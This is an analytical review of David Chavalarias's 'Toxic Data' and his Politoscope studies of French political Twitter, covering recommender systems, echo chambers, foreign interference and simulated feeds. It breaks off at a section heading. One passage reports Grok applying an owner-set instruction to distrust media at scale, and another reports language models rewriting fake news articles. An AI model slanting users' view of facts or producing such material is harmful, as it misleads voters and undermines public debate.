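# David Chavalarias's "Toxic Data" and his research on social-media algorithms and democracy

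## Chavalarias and the argument of "Toxic Data"

David Chavalarias (born 1975) is a French mathematician who studies how opinions and political groups form on social media. He is a research director at the CNRS, the French national research agency, and directs the Paris Complex Systems Institute (ISC-PIF). In his 2022 book *Toxic Data*, he argues that the big social-media platforms make their money by selling the power to influence people, and that democracies cannot survive alongside this business model. Much of his evidence comes from the Politoscope, an ISC-PIF project that has collected and mapped French political messages on Twitter (now X) since 2016.

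Chavalarias studied at the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan and passed the agrégation, the competitive examination for teachers, in mathematics. Aboulazm's *David Chavalarias, Toxic Data* (2023) recounts that he then joined a research centre in applied epistemology at the École Polytechnique. According to VideoLectures' *David Chavalarias*, his early research there used models of many interacting agents to study how preferences and social networks form. *Toxic Data* likewise treats a country's public opinion as a system with its own dynamics.

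Flammarion published the first edition of Chavalarias's *Toxic data* in March 2022. The paperback came out in the Champs Actuel series in 2023, and Flammarion reprinted it in 2025.

### From cheap contact to saleable influence

Chavalarias argues on page 13 that Big Tech's present business model, which turns social influence into merchandise, is incompatible with the survival of democracies. Julien Schuh, a professor of French literature at Paris Nanterre, quotes this thesis in a June 2026 review that follows the argument closely (Schuh, in *Les réseaux sociaux, incompatibles avec la démocratie ?*). The argument starts from two facts about online communication. Anyone can now talk with a very large number of people, across borders, at almost no cost. Users can also copy a message instantly and without limit, so a movement of opinion grows much faster than offline. Schuh contrasts this with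 a thirty-second Super Bowl advertisement, which costs several million dollars, a price that shuts out nearly everyone. A meme costs almost nothing, and American far-right activists aimed many at French voters in 2017.

Easier contact also changes who groups with whom. Sociologists call people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves homophily, and in 1954 Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton distinguished likeness of status (class, profession, age, sex) from likeness of values. Chavalarias holds that people group mainly by status offline and by values online. On page 44, he asks whether Twitter pushes people towards the same views or only makes visible the alignments they already had. He answers that more frequent and faster interaction has strengthened social influence, and that this explains why people have become easier to manipulate over the past decade or so. But a map of who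 agrees with whom would look much the same whether Twitter had changed people's views or only revealed them.

A recommender system selects and orders what each user of a platform sees. Chavalarias places the turning point in 2006, when Facebook's news feed replaced chronological order with selection by algorithm. He says most people still imagine that a social network works like email, where they write to people who read them and read what others have sent. He gave figures that contradict this in sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry on digital dependence, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 3* (2026). Researchers at his institute, chiefly Paul Bouchaud, audited X's feed and found that users had not asked for a third of the messages in it. Users also have time to read only about 3% of the posts from accounts they follow. Someone who follows 600 people therefore sees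 a small sample of their posts, which the platform selects.

Two mechanisms shape the sample. In what Chavalarias calls reinforcement, the platform offers users more of what they have already liked. In "algorithmic contagion", it also offers that content to their contacts. A user who enjoys a video attacking wind farms gets more of them, and soon the user's friends do too. Each of them then sees the idea confirmed by people they know, which feeds confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing beliefs. This produces what he calls "reality bubbles" and, at the scale of a group, echo chambers, like-minded communities in which information circulates easily but which it seldom leaves. As an example, in CNRS News' *How social networks manipulate public opinion* (2022), an interview from the month of the book's publication, he cites Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen's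 disclosure that over 80% of Covid disinformation on the platform went to fewer than 4% of users.

Other biases come from the goal that platforms set for their software. According to Haugen, Facebook's main criterion until 2018 was the time people spent on content, and afterwards it was engagement, such as clicks, comments and shares. People give more attention to negative information than to positive (negativity bias). Given one headline that a vaccine is 90% effective and another that it causes sterility, most will open the second. A feed built to maximise engagement will therefore show more negative content. In a later interview, Droits & Libertés' *Réseaux sociaux* (2026), Chavalarias adds that, over the longer term, people who post insults and attacks gain followers faster and so more easily become influencers. Propagandists can also use repetition, since people more readily believe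 a statement they have met several times. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm", used this method.

The platforms infer users' habits, desires and values from their behaviour, then sell advertisers access to receptive users at the right moment. Parties and states buy the same service. Chavalarias told the inquiry that Facebook let Russia use its advertising service for political targeting around the most recent European and French legislative elections. A campaign can test a message on part of the public before launching it, and it can tell two groups opposite things without either finding out. That last point seems the strongest in this part of the book, because opponents cannot answer a message they never see, regardless of how persuadable people are.

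### Why more "social" means less stable

Chavalarias supports the commercial argument with a hypothesis from systems theory, named after Heinz von Foerster, a founder of second-order cybernetics, and Jean-Pierre Dupuy, formerly a professor at the École Polytechnique. According to this hypothesis, as people learn more about what others are doing, their collective movements gain momentum, grow larger and become harder to predict. But anyone with data on the whole population's behaviour can predict them better. Platforms have such data and earn money from forecasts, so they profit from making their services more "social", which makes the society that uses them less stable.

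The theory also gives great weight to the early stages of a movement. In a February 2023 talk, which Aboulazm summarises, Chavalarias illustrated this with a model by the mathematician George Pólya. In its simplest version, an urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If *r* of the first *n* draws were red, the chance that the next is red is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The share of red balls can eventually settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending largely on the first few draws. An observer who arrived late would see a stable majority and might mistake it for an inherent property of the urn. By analogy, a few hundred coordinated accounts can strongly influence a controversy at its start but have hardly any effect once it has settled.

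In the same talk, he concluded from Matthew Salganik's experiment on music downloads that more social influence makes success easier to predict. Salganik's team is better known for finding that hits became *less* predictable when listeners could see one another's choices, since different songs won in separate copies of the same market. Both can be true if the forecaster can see the early downloads, as a platform can.

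Chavalarias goes on to argue that very polarized populations are much more predictable and much more profitable because they have sharp dividing lines. This incentive is plausible, but it doesn't show that any company has pursued division for profit. He told the inquiry that the faults in the platforms' design do not necessarily come from an intention to harm.

### The spread of "islamo-gauchisme"

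The book's example of a fringe theme entering national debate is the label "islamo-gauchisme" (Islamo-leftism), which accuses parts of the left of complicity with Islamists. Maplestone's *Islamo-leftism* traces the term to a 2002 book by the political scientist Pierre-André Taguieff. For years it circulated mainly on the far right. After the murder of the schoolteacher Samuel Paty in October 2020, government ministers took it up, including the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, and the education minister, Jean-Michel Blanquer. In February 2021 the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, said that Islamo-leftism was blighting the whole of society and asked for an official investigation.

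Chavalarias answered with a Politoscope study of more than 290 million political tweets, posted since 2016 by over 11 million accounts. The label appeared alongside words associated with treason, corruption, menace and alliance with the enemy, and he concluded that people used it mainly to discredit a political community, whatever it was supposed to describe. Accounts with no explicit political allegiance mentioned the label more often in the four months after October 2020 than in the whole period from 2016 until then. He concluded that ministers had spread the label to these accounts in four months, after the far right had struggled to do so for more than four years.

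For Chavalarias, the episode shows how a small group can set the terms of debate, as politicians and the public came to frame issues more often the way the far right does. The tweet counts support this, but they fit poorly with the book's focus on platforms. After four years of tweeting, the label was still used mostly within one camp. It spread when members of the government used it publicly and broadcasters and newspapers, including Europe 1, CNews and *Le Figaro*, repeated it. The counts do not isolate the effect of a recommender system. Chavalarias also suggests that the governing party wanted to weaken the left-wing La France insoumise before the 2022 election while keeping pace with the far right, but this is an interpretation of the party's strategy that tweets cannot confirm.

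### The conjecture

On page 172 Chavalarias presents his conclusion as a conjecture. He writes that worldwide digital infrastructures that manage social data and sell social influence stabilise totalitarian states and destabilise democracies. As things stand, democratic regimes "can therefore only be transitional regimes", on the way to illiberal democracies or even totalitarian regimes, which are the only stable ones under the digital economy of social influence. Because the claim applies only to democracy combined with this kind of business, it leaves open that democracy could last if the business changed.

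In his 2022 interview, Chavalarias described how a news feed could bring down a regime in France through its two-round presidential election. Negative campaigning splits the electorate into hostile blocs. Voters whose candidate is eliminated in the first round hate both finalists, so they abstain or cast a populist vote. If enough people abstain, a candidate whom most of the country rejects can win with the ballots of 20 to 30% of voters.

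Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Chavalarias documents that platforms rank what people read and sell targeted access to them, that political and foreign actors exploit this, and that certain words and stories spread through certain groups of accounts. He takes the biases from psychology and infers the size of the effect on votes. In 2022 he pointed out that 10% of French Twitter users came to 900,000 people, more than the gap between Marine Le Pen and either Jean-Luc Mélenchon or François Fillon in the first round of 2017. This shows that the race was close, but not that anyone has ever reversed the opinions of 10% of users. The step from lost elections to the fate of regimes is conjecture.

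The claim is also hard to refute as stated because it sets no deadline, so a democracy that survives may not have finished its transition. Testing it would require a fixed period and a measure of democratic health. Countries that kept both the advertising model and their liberal institutions for several decades would then count against it. So would a finding that democratic decline is unrelated to how much citizens depend on engagement-ranked feeds, or experiments in which removing the ranking changed neither opinions nor hostility. The other half of the claim, about totalitarian states, would be weakened if their stability turned out to come from censorship and police, with the trade in influence adding little. Chavalarias named Jair Bolsonaro's Brazil as an example of the danger in March 2022, and Bolsonaro lost the presidential election that October. One defeat is weak evidence against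 a claim about the long run, but a series of them would be hard to reconcile with it.

### Objections from Schuh, Cardon and Boyer

Schuh finds the book well documented but doubts its claim of a shift from status to values. He says that status still sorts people and that digital life is only part of social life. This is a good objection, and it is hard to answer with Twitter data. Users seldom state their income or profession on their accounts, so a group that appears to share values may also share a social class.

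He also complains that the book does not examine how platforms interact with other media. Chavalarias had addressed this two months earlier in the Droits & Libertés interview, where he says that social networks "don't do everything" and have most effect in combination with traditional media. A false story usually stays in the echo chamber where it began. If a television channel or newspaper repeats it, the story gains credibility and reaches audiences that the original group could not, then returns to the networks and goes viral. He calls this a cycle of "laundering". It describes the spread of "islamo-gauchisme" better than the feed-centred account does, although that was a label and not a false report. It also makes editors partly responsible, since the cycle depends on their willingness to take part. Chavalarias still maintains that a network, because it personalises its messages, influences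 people much more than television does for the same exposure time, but he gives no measurement to support this.

The sociologist Dominique Cardon made a different criticism in 2019: researchers who worry about fake news count how far it spreads and pay too little attention to how people receive it. Chavalarias largely agrees. He says that most false stories reach almost nobody, and that fake news is a real problem but not necessarily the main one. Most of the content that platforms promote or demote is opinion, slanted comment and speculation about the future, which no fact-checker can rule true or false. People may forget what they read about Volodymyr Zelensky but keep the feeling that he does not deserve defending. Chavalarias cites an experiment in which seven weeks of X's recommender system moved users' views of Zelensky, which is the kind of evidence about reception that Cardon asked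 for. However, this reply is about slow shifts of sentiment, while much of *Toxic Data* concerns disinformation campaigns. Showing such shifts requires different evidence from a count of false stories.

Bertrand Boyer, a French marine infantry officer who writes on cyber conflict, goes further in *Mythes et limites de l'influence sur les réseaux sociaux* (2025). He quotes Chavalarias on how undecided people look to others when deciding, and grants that influence may work this way in an election. But he argues that online messages generally strengthen beliefs people already hold, and that digital campaigns succeed only with prior groundwork. The Chinese operation known as "Spamouflage" used nearly 7,000 Facebook accounts and 954 pages, and failed. The Wagner group did better in the Central African Republic, where it first studied local grievances, then paid opinion leaders and radio stations,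 and only later moved online. If Boyer is right, the influence that platforms sell is less reliable than their customers suppose. Online messages can still increase polarization, though, because strengthening what each camp already believes is enough to drive the camps apart.

### Owners and chatbots

Schuh's last objection is that the book leaves out owners who use their own platforms as instruments. The omission is partly a matter of timing, since the first edition appeared seven months before Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter. That edition attributes the harm to a commercial design. Chavalarias took up the new situation in a second book, *Elon Musk en 50 tweets* (Chavalarias, 2025), which Seuil published in June 2025. It uses fifty of Musk's posts to examine his view of the world, his methods and his alliances. In its description of the book, the publisher states explicitly that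 money is not Musk's priority.

In his March 2026 testimony, Chavalarias told the deputies that some owners now openly treat their networks as political weapons. Musk posted during Donald Trump's campaign that he meant to stuff users with his ideas, and Pavel Durov wrote to every Telegram user in Spain to attack a law barring minors from social media. Chavalarias also described a strategy that worries him more than ordinary law-breaking, in which a company breaks the law fast enough to sway public opinion and get the law changed, or obtain a pardon, before it is penalized.

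His main example of generative AI is Grok, the chatbot built into X, which posts tens of millions of replies there. Its standing instructions are public, and one is to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. He regards this as an editorial line applied at enormous scale. On the morning of the hearing, he asked Grok how it interpreted the instruction. Grok answered that the rule reverses the usual presumption of trust in the media, and that even a shift of 5 to 15% in how users perceive facts could change elections. He read this answer to the deputies and warned them to take it as the output of a language model, though he thought there was some truth in it. The published instruction is solid evidence of what the company wants, but he should have given his warning more weight, because a chatbot's estimate of its own influence is not a measurement.

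Schuh suggests, based on Grok, that such platforms now offer control over what people say in public more than they sell social influence. If so, the original thesis on page 13 is too narrow. An owner with political aims can run a network at a loss, and a ban on targeted advertising would not change Grok's instructions.

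## What the Politoscope observed in French elections

Politoscope data consist of posts and reposts by politically active Twitter users. Researchers can use them to trace how French political camps formed, split and passed on stories. The data do not include what each user's feed displayed. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* (Gaumont, Panahi and Chavalarias, 2018) describes the method and applies it to the 2017 presidential election.

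### From reposts to political communities

For eleven months before the vote, the team collected tweets by and about more than 3,000 political figures, along with tweets containing any of a few dozen political keywords. The collection came to almost 60 million tweets involving more than 2.4 million accounts. The team estimated that bots sent less than 5% of the tweets.

The method sorts accounts by who retweets whom, not by the content of the tweets. It follows the sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who in 1890 defined a social group as people who imitate one another; a retweet counts as imitation because it is an exact copy. The team first draws a graph of the retweets from a two-week period. Each point is an account, and each link is weighted by how often two accounts retweeted each other. They then delete every link whose weight is below a threshold, *w*. For most of the study *w* was 3, which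 kept roughly the strongest tenth of the links.

Next, the Louvain algorithm sorts the accounts into groups. It searches for the division with the highest modularity, meaning the share of reposts that fall inside groups minus the share that would fall there if every account kept its number of reposts but had random partners. The algorithm starts with each account alone, moves accounts into a neighbour's group whenever that raises modularity, then treats each group as a single point and repeats. The researchers name the communities after their leading politicians and call the accounts left without a community "the sea".

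Suppose each pair among Ana, Ben and Chloé has exchanged six reposts, as has each pair among Denis, Emma and Farid. Chloé and Denis have exchanged four. Gaël has reposted Ana once and Emma twice. With *w* = 3, Gaël's links disappear and he goes into the sea. The other links add up to 40 reposts, of which 36 (90%) fall within the two trios. Each trio has half of the link ends, so if partners were random, ½² + ½² = 50% of reposts would fall within the trios. The modularity is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Moving Chloé into Denis's group would lower it to 0.12, and merging everyone into one group would lower it to 0, so the algorithm returns the two trios as separate communities.

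The team repeated this every week with overlapping periods, which let them follow accounts from one community to another. Between August 2016 and May 2017, they placed nearly 190,000 accounts in a community at least once. They argue that people who repeatedly repost the same political account usually agree with it, although a single repost can be mockery.

### Two checks on the map

To test the sorting, the researchers read about 5,000 account profiles by hand, half from the political figures they followed and half drawn at random. Only 1,299 declared support for a candidate. Among the declared supporters who had tweeted at least ten times in the fortnight, the algorithm's choice of party matched the profile about 94% of the time, but it found only 63 to 64% of them. Each community on the map therefore consists mostly of one political camp's supporters but leaves out many of them. The test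 may also overstate the method's accuracy, as the team acknowledges, because people who announce their party in their profile are probably easier to classify than others.

Emmanuel Macron's new party was an exception. The algorithm placed 14 followed accounts with it, but only one of them declared support for the party. Gaumont and colleagues think the others were politicians from older parties who already relayed pro-Macron messages without saying so in their profiles. That is plausible, since many such politicians did join him, but in February 2017 nobody could have known whether the algorithm had misclassified them.

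The second check compared the maps with the news. Macron's community hardly grew when he announced his candidacy (427 accounts the week before, 561 that week, 472 the week after). It reached 749 in the week that President François Hollande decided not to seek re-election, and 1,479 a week later. When the Socialist primary winner, Benoît Hamon, absorbed the community of his defeated rival Manuel Valls, only 959 of its 2,075 accounts remained, and many of the others went to Macron. Between the two rounds, the map split into three groups: Macron's supporters, Marine Le Pen's, and people who refused to choose.

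The match is impressive, but the researchers chose the events afterwards, and a chaotic eleven-month campaign offers many to choose from. They also say the maps sometimes showed a shift before the press reported it, but to establish that they would have to publish forecasts in advance and count the wrong ones.

### Who shared false news in 2017

To study false news, the team used a database from the newspaper *Le Monde* that listed 179 false stories, each with an article debunking it. They found 4,888 shares of links to the false stories and 1,275 shares of the debunks. Gaumont and colleagues give the first figure as 0.081% of all tweets, but this is an arithmetic error, since 4,888 out of 60 million is about 0.008%.

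| Community | Shares of false stories | Shares of debunks |
|---|---|---|
| François Fillon (right) | 2,481 (50.8%) | 15 (1.2%) |
| Marine Le Pen (far right) | 1,086 (22.2%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon (radical left) | 143 (2.9%) | 98 (7.7%) |
| Emmanuel Macron (centre) | 65 (1.3%) | 499 (39.1%) |
| Benoît Hamon (left) | 21 (0.4%) | 69 (5.4%) |
| Other communities | 170 (3.5%) | 100 (7.8%) |
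| The sea | 922 (18.9%) | 486 (38.1%) |

Two communities produced 73% of the false-news shares. The sea of loosely attached users posted 43% of all tweets but only 18.9% of the false news, so organised activists spread these stories far more. The researchers could not tell whether the accounts responsible were run by party figures, ordinary activists, bots or foreigners posing as French supporters.

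These shares depend on *Le Monde*'s choice of stories, and a centre-left newspaper may more readily notice falsehoods on the right. The count also covers only links, which leaves out memes, screenshots and typed rumours. The left-right gap is too wide for a modest bias in the list to explain, but the very low total could be a serious underestimate.

Gaumont and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each kind of news spread between communities. If *pᵢ* is the share of reposts in community *i*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, and 2^*H* is the equivalent number of equally active communities. For example, reposts split evenly between two communities give *H* = 1 and 2^*H* = 2. The equivalent number was 3.78 for false stories, 7.67 for debunks and about 13 for all political retweets. The team also found that most retweets stay in the community where they began, but this is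 partly because the method defines communities by dense reposting. The comparison between kinds of news is better evidence of echo chambers, since it uses the same communities for all of them.

On average, a false story was shared 27 times and a debunk 7 times, but false news circulated in a narrower part of the map. The corrections mostly reached other people. Fillon's community shared 2,481 links to false stories and 15 to debunks. These results only partly support *Toxic Data*. They document closed groups in which falsehoods circulate almost uncorrected, but they give no sign that false news flooded political Twitter as a whole.

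### Who moved first in 2022

Chavalarias told CNRS News that by the next presidential election, two influential far-right communities had appeared, one around the commentator Éric Zemmour and the other around Florian Philippot, whose supporters had been especially active against the government during the pandemic. Many people who had supported Fillon or Le Pen online in 2017 had joined these communities.

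In *Unveiling Political Influence Through Social Media* (2025), Achitouv and Chavalarias tried to identify which communities led this campaign and which followed. They used 288 million tweets from September 2021 to December 2022 to count how many tweets each of eight communities posted per day on each of eleven topics. This gave 88 time series, each 419 days long. They then analysed the day-to-day changes with convergent cross mapping, a technique ecologists use to find out which species affect one another.

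The technique assumes that if X influences Y, then X leaves traces in Y's history. To test whether X influences Y, the researcher describes each day by Y's recent values, (*y*(*t*), *y*(*t*−*τ*), …, *y*(*t*−(*E*−1)*τ*)), and finds the *E* + 1 other days on which those values were most similar. A weighted average of X on those days gives an estimate of X for the day being described. The researcher then computes the correlation *ρ* between the estimates and the true values of X, and concludes that X influences Y if *ρ* rises as more days are included in the calculation. In one passage, Achitouv and Chavalarias state the rule backwards, estimating Y from X's history, which would reverse every finding. This is probably a slip in the text, because the equation they cite for their results estimates X from Y's history.

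Achitouv and Chavalarias found that Zemmour's community influenced more communities than any other and that none influenced it. Macron's and Mélenchon's communities influenced each other. The strongest effects came after two or three days, most often on health and foreign policy. Ecology was the second concern of the French, after purchasing power, but it was the most central topic in only one of the 18 campaign weeks, compared with five of the 24 weeks after the election. The researchers suspect that the parties deliberately pushed issues that favoured them. The Omicron wave and Russia's invasion of Ukraine would also have drawn attention away from ecology, whatever the parties intended.

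"Influence" here means that one community's volume of tweets helps explain another's. Testing whether one group causes another to react would require an experiment that randomly changes what the first group posts. Without one, a shared cause can look like influence. If the invasion of Ukraine prompted every community to tweet, but Zemmour's supporters reacted two days before the others, they would appear to lead the rest. The minimum correlation (*ρ*) also matters, because 88 series make 7,656 ordered pairs, and some will correlate strongly by chance. Achitouv and Chavalarias used a minimum of 0.5 for some results and 0.4 or 0.25 for others, in one case so that every community would have a result. Zemmour won about 7% of the vote, and a rise in tweets does not show that anyone changed their mind, since people also tweet to disagree.

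### American memes and Russian leaks in 2017

Chavalarias told CNRS News that his team had observed three kinds of manipulation in 2017: false stories that smear a candidate, leaks timed so that nobody can check them before the vote, and masses of slanted messages from people who hide their identities. American activists mainly used the third. His team saw messages hostile to Hamon, Mélenchon or Macron, written in language typical of Fillon's or Mélenchon's supporters. They actually came from foreigners, presumably members of the American far right, whom the researchers monitored on the anonymous message board 4chan.

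According to Chavalarias, the disguise exploits undecided people's habit of looking to others, and the extra activity leads the recommender system to show the content beyond its original circle. The 2017 maps contain an English-speaking nationalist community beside Le Pen's, made up partly of Trump supporters and British Brexit supporters. This is good evidence that foreigners took part, but it can't show how many French voters mistook a disguised message for a neighbour's opinion, because people who posted openly in English were not in disguise.

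The best-known leak, the "Macron Leaks", came out on the eve of the second round. According to ICCT's *Russia and the Far Right* (2024), a report from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, the hackers used malware developed by Russian military intelligence, and American alt-right accounts amplified the stolen documents. Macron won with about 66% of the vote. Russian-run accounts seem to have written little in French on Twitter. *Unsupervised Machine Learning of Open Source Russian Twitter Data Reveals Global Scope* (2018) identified 588 French messages in a collection of tweets from Russian accounts, against 3,522 in German. The French messages clustered around the election, though, and the researchers thought other accounts missing from the collection might have targeted France.

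### The "republican front" in 2024

Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, after the far-right Rassemblement National (RN) won the European elections in France. On 30 June, the day of the first round, Chavalarias published *Minuit moins dix à l'horloge de Poutine* ("Ten to midnight on Putin's clock"), a study based only on data from X. He argued that the Kremlin wanted to bring the RN to power, and that the last obstacle was the "republican front", rival parties' habit of uniting against the far right in the second round.

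Euractiv's *Russia targets social media during French legislative campaign* lists the tactics Chavalarias attributes to Russia. Some were meant to make the far right look normal. Others were meant to make the rest of the electorate unwilling to vote for one another's candidates, for instance by amplifying the horrors of Gaza among supporters of La France insoumise while increasing fear of anti-Semitism among other voters. The list also includes targeted advertisements against Macron and a fake website for his Ensemble coalition that made it look as if the coalition was buying votes for €100. Chavalarias adds that the Kremlin helped promote the term "islamo-gauchisme", though his own tweet counts suggest that its main promoters were French ministers.

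Other investigators have also found evidence of Russian operations. DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) describes a network of fake news sites that used language models to rewrite articles with a more conservative slant, and links it to a probable Russian operation called CopyCop. ABC News' *Russian-linked cybercampaigns put bull's-eye on France's Olympics and elections* describes how more than 1,000 Russia-linked bots relayed photographs of Stars of David that vandals had painted around Paris in October 2023. According to a French intelligence report, the Russian security service, the FSB, had ordered the graffiti. Russia denies running such campaigns.

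The New World's *How Putin lost the French election* said of the Kremlin's efforts, ["Yet it did not work"](#). Chavalarias had told Euractiv that the republican front was "crumbling", and The Moscow Times' *Russia following elections in France very closely* (2024) reported that the main question before the second round on 7 July was whether the RN would win an absolute majority. More than 200 left and centre candidates then withdrew to avoid splitting the vote against the RN, which finished third.

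This result doesn't rule out an effect from the operations, since the RN might have won even fewer seats without them. But the republican front held, days after Chavalarias had said it was giving way. In *The 2024 French legislative elections*, Gougou (2024) finds that the vote confirmed a three-way split dating from after the 2019 European elections, which makes it less likely that the campaigns of spring 2024 caused a large shift. The RN still gained some leverage, because the minority government that followed depended on its tolerance in parliament.

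Maxime Audinet, a researcher at the French military's strategic research institute, said in response to the study that work since 2016 points to an "at best very limited" effect, and that researchers still know little about how people receive such messages. Marxistarkiv's *Ryskt stöd till Le Pen*, a Swedish translation of a press article, quotes a specialist who had noticed no marked foreign interference in the campaign, only constant "background noise" from pro-Russian accounts and the American far right. Chavalarias conceded to Euractiv that data from X cannot reflect what happens across the country, and that researchers can hardly establish causal chains without an intelligence service's methods.

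### From activity to voters

The same difficulty affects all the Politoscope studies. Gaumont and colleagues estimated that France had over 15 million active Twitter users in 2017, in a population of 67 million. The nearly 190,000 accounts they assigned to a community would equal about 0.4% of registered voters, even if each belonged to a different French adult. Many of these accounts belong to opinion leaders and political media, so they may matter more than their number suggests if they influence their readers. Reposts cannot establish that influence, because most people who read a post leave no public trace, and someone who reposts a story may have believed it already.

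Better data will be hard to get because X ended free access for researchers in 2023. Achitouv and Chavalarias say the Politoscope stopped recording French political Twitter that year, so the team has no equivalent of its 2017 and 2022 maps for the presidential election of 18 April and 2 May 2027.

Most of what is known about operations against that election comes from officials and journalists. In October 2026 the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, counted about a hundred digital interference operations since the summer, according to David's *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d'opérations » numériques d'ingérences étrangères* (2026). Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (2026) describes at least three cases in two weeks, including some in which Russian networks posed as popular French media. The targets that summer included the centrists Édouard Philippe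 and Gabriel Attal and the social democrat Raphaël Glucksmann. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation.

Few people saw these fakes directly, although the press covered them widely, according to RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026). European Pravda's *How Kremlin is trying to influence the French elections* (2026) also reports that the operations against Philippe and Glucksmann attracted little attention on social media, even though one AI-generated video was "quite difficult" to recognise as a fake. Nuñez's hundred operations therefore reflect how hard the attackers are trying and how many attempts the authorities detect. Facta's *I tentativi di ingerenza della Russia sulle presidenziali francesi* (2026) reports that Le Pen led the polls in late August with 33 to 35%, and fakes that few people saw directly are unlikely to explain a lead of that size.

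Press coverage can spread a fake story that had failed to find an audience, and RTL's *Les ingérences russes s'invitent dans la campagne de 2027* (2026) notes that some people consider it counterproductive to publicise the attacks. Gaumont and colleagues raised the same problem in 2018. They warned that because false stories tend to stay in a few communities, a nationwide correction could introduce a story to communities that had never seen it, and some readers would believe the story over the correction. They suggested directing corrections at the communities where a story is already circulating, which requires the kind of map that the team can no longer make from free data.

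## Simulated and real tests of engagement-ranked feeds

The Politoscope data do not include the feeds themselves, so Chavalarias and two colleagues at his institute, Bouchaud and Panahi, built a simulated Twitter in which they could change the ranking software while keeping everything else the same. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society* (2023) describes the model. The *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* published the study in January 2024 as *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society*. Other researchers have altered real users' feeds to test whether ranking by engagement makes a feed more hostile, and whether a more hostile feed changes its readers.

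### How the simulated users behave

The simulated users, or agents, hold opinions on a circle because French political accounts form a ring on the retweet map. Positions run from −1 to +1 and the two ends meet, so two opinions can be at most 1 apart.

Each step of the simulation is a day. An agent posts some messages, scrolls through the previous day's messages from the accounts it follows, and stops to read a few. Negativity bias makes it more likely to stop at a negative one. It may then repost what it has read, with a probability that falls roughly exponentially as the author's opinion gets further from its own. If agent *i* reposts agent *j*, its opinion changes:

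*oᵢ* ← *oᵢ* + *λᵢ*(*oⱼ* − *oᵢ*)

Here *λᵢ* measures how easily *i* is influenced. If an agent at 0.2 with *λ* = 0.1 reposts an agent at 0.6, the first agent moves to 0.24. Reading without reposting does not change an agent's position. The team made this simplification because they had no data on what people saw.

Agents also drop accounts they disagree with. For every account it follows, an agent keeps a running disagreement score:

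*δ*(*t* + 1) = *γ*(*δ*(*t*) + *n*|*oᵢ* − *oⱼ*|)

Here, *n* is the number of messages from *j* that *i* read that day, and *γ*, which is below 1, makes old disagreements fade. Once *δ* exceeds a threshold *τ*, *i* unfollows *j* and follows a random friend of a friend. If *γ* = 0.9, *τ* = 0.5, the gap in opinion is 0.3 and *i* reads one message from *j* a day, then *δ* is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 after the first day and 0.9 × (0.27 + 0.3) = 0.513 after the second, so *i* unfollows *j* on day two.

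This rule is strict because, if neither opinion moves, the score levels off at nine times the gap, so an agent will keep an account it reads daily only if the two opinions are within about 0.056 of each other. Agents would sort themselves into like-minded groups under any feed, so the simulation can only test how much ranking adds to this sorting. The team set *γ* and *τ* arbitrarily but found the same qualitative results with other values.

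### Four feeds for one population

To make the agents resemble real people, the team took the 110,000 most active accounts in the Politoscope data for autumn 2021 and estimated how often each posted, where it stood politically and how far a message could be from its own views and still be reposted. They used a language model to find the negative messages among 190,000 tweets by 500 users. After a simulated month, more than 75% of the agents' opinions were within 0.05 of the real accounts' positions. This is a weaker test than it may seem if most people's opinions hardly change in a month. Among accounts that moved by more than 0.05, the error was under 25% for just over 60%.

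The team then gave this population four different feeds:

- **Chrono** is a chronological feed.
- **Neg** predicts what an agent will repost from whether the message is negative and how much negative content the agent has reposted before.
- **Pop** predicts it from the popularity of the author and the message, and from how often the agent has reposted that author.
- **PopNeg** uses all of this information.

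The three ranked feeds start with the messages an agent is most likely to repost. For each feed, the team calculated what Chavalarias calls algorithmic negativity bias (Γ), which is the percentage of messages in the feed that are negative divided by the percentage of the followed accounts' messages that are negative. If 40% of the followed accounts' messages are negative but 50.4% of those in the feed are, Γ is 1.26.

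### What the simulation found

On the real network, Neg had the largest average effect of the three algorithms compared with Chrono, showing users 26% more negative content. Even Pop, which has no information about sentiment, overexposed agents to negativity, probably because negative messages attract more reposts and so become popular. In further runs with 25,000 agents on artificial networks, Γ rose above 1 whenever agents had any negativity bias, and the strength of that bias made little difference.

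Opinions followed a different pattern. Neg left opinions within each political group about as varied as Chrono did, while Pop and PopNeg made them more uniform and moved the groups further apart. The best predictor of a repost was how often the agent had reposted that author before. In this part of the model, then, favoring familiar authors divides agents more than favoring negative posts does, although Chavalarias often treats the two as one problem in his public argument.

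After two months on the simulation's artificial networks, agents who posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the 1% most reposted as in the whole population. Agents who never posted anything negative disappeared from that top 1% under all three ranked feeds. But Chrono also favoured negative authors significantly, because agents stop at negative messages more often in any feed. This overrepresentation therefore reflects both the users' own bias and the effect of the software.

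The study's main figure, an overexposure of "up to 300%" for some users, is not good evidence against ranking. Chavalarias and colleagues attribute such cases to a feedback loop between users' bias and software that learns from it. However, their chart of overexposure stops at a ratio of 3.5, and its caption puts the share of users above that ratio at 3.1% under Chrono, 2.6% under both Neg and Pop, and 3.6% under PopNeg. Chrono does not learn from users, yet about the same share of its users exceed 3.5. Small samples of messages may explain much of this extreme overexposure. If 5% of the posts from followed accounts are negative, a user who sees one negative message among five already has a ratio of 4.

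The researchers conclude that systems designed only to maximise engagement "necessarily" overexpose people to negativity. In the model, this follows almost directly from the rules, since software that selects for reposts will learn to supply what agents stop to read. This doesn't show that real feeds do the same. The team had neither Twitter's code nor records of what users saw, so they used the network of reposts and quotations as a stand-in for who saw whose messages. PopNeg reproduced how often pairs of accounts reposted each other more than ten times a month, while Pop overestimated this and Chrono underestimated it. That is a good sign that the imitation is reasonable, but other software could produce the same pattern.

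### Hostility in real feeds

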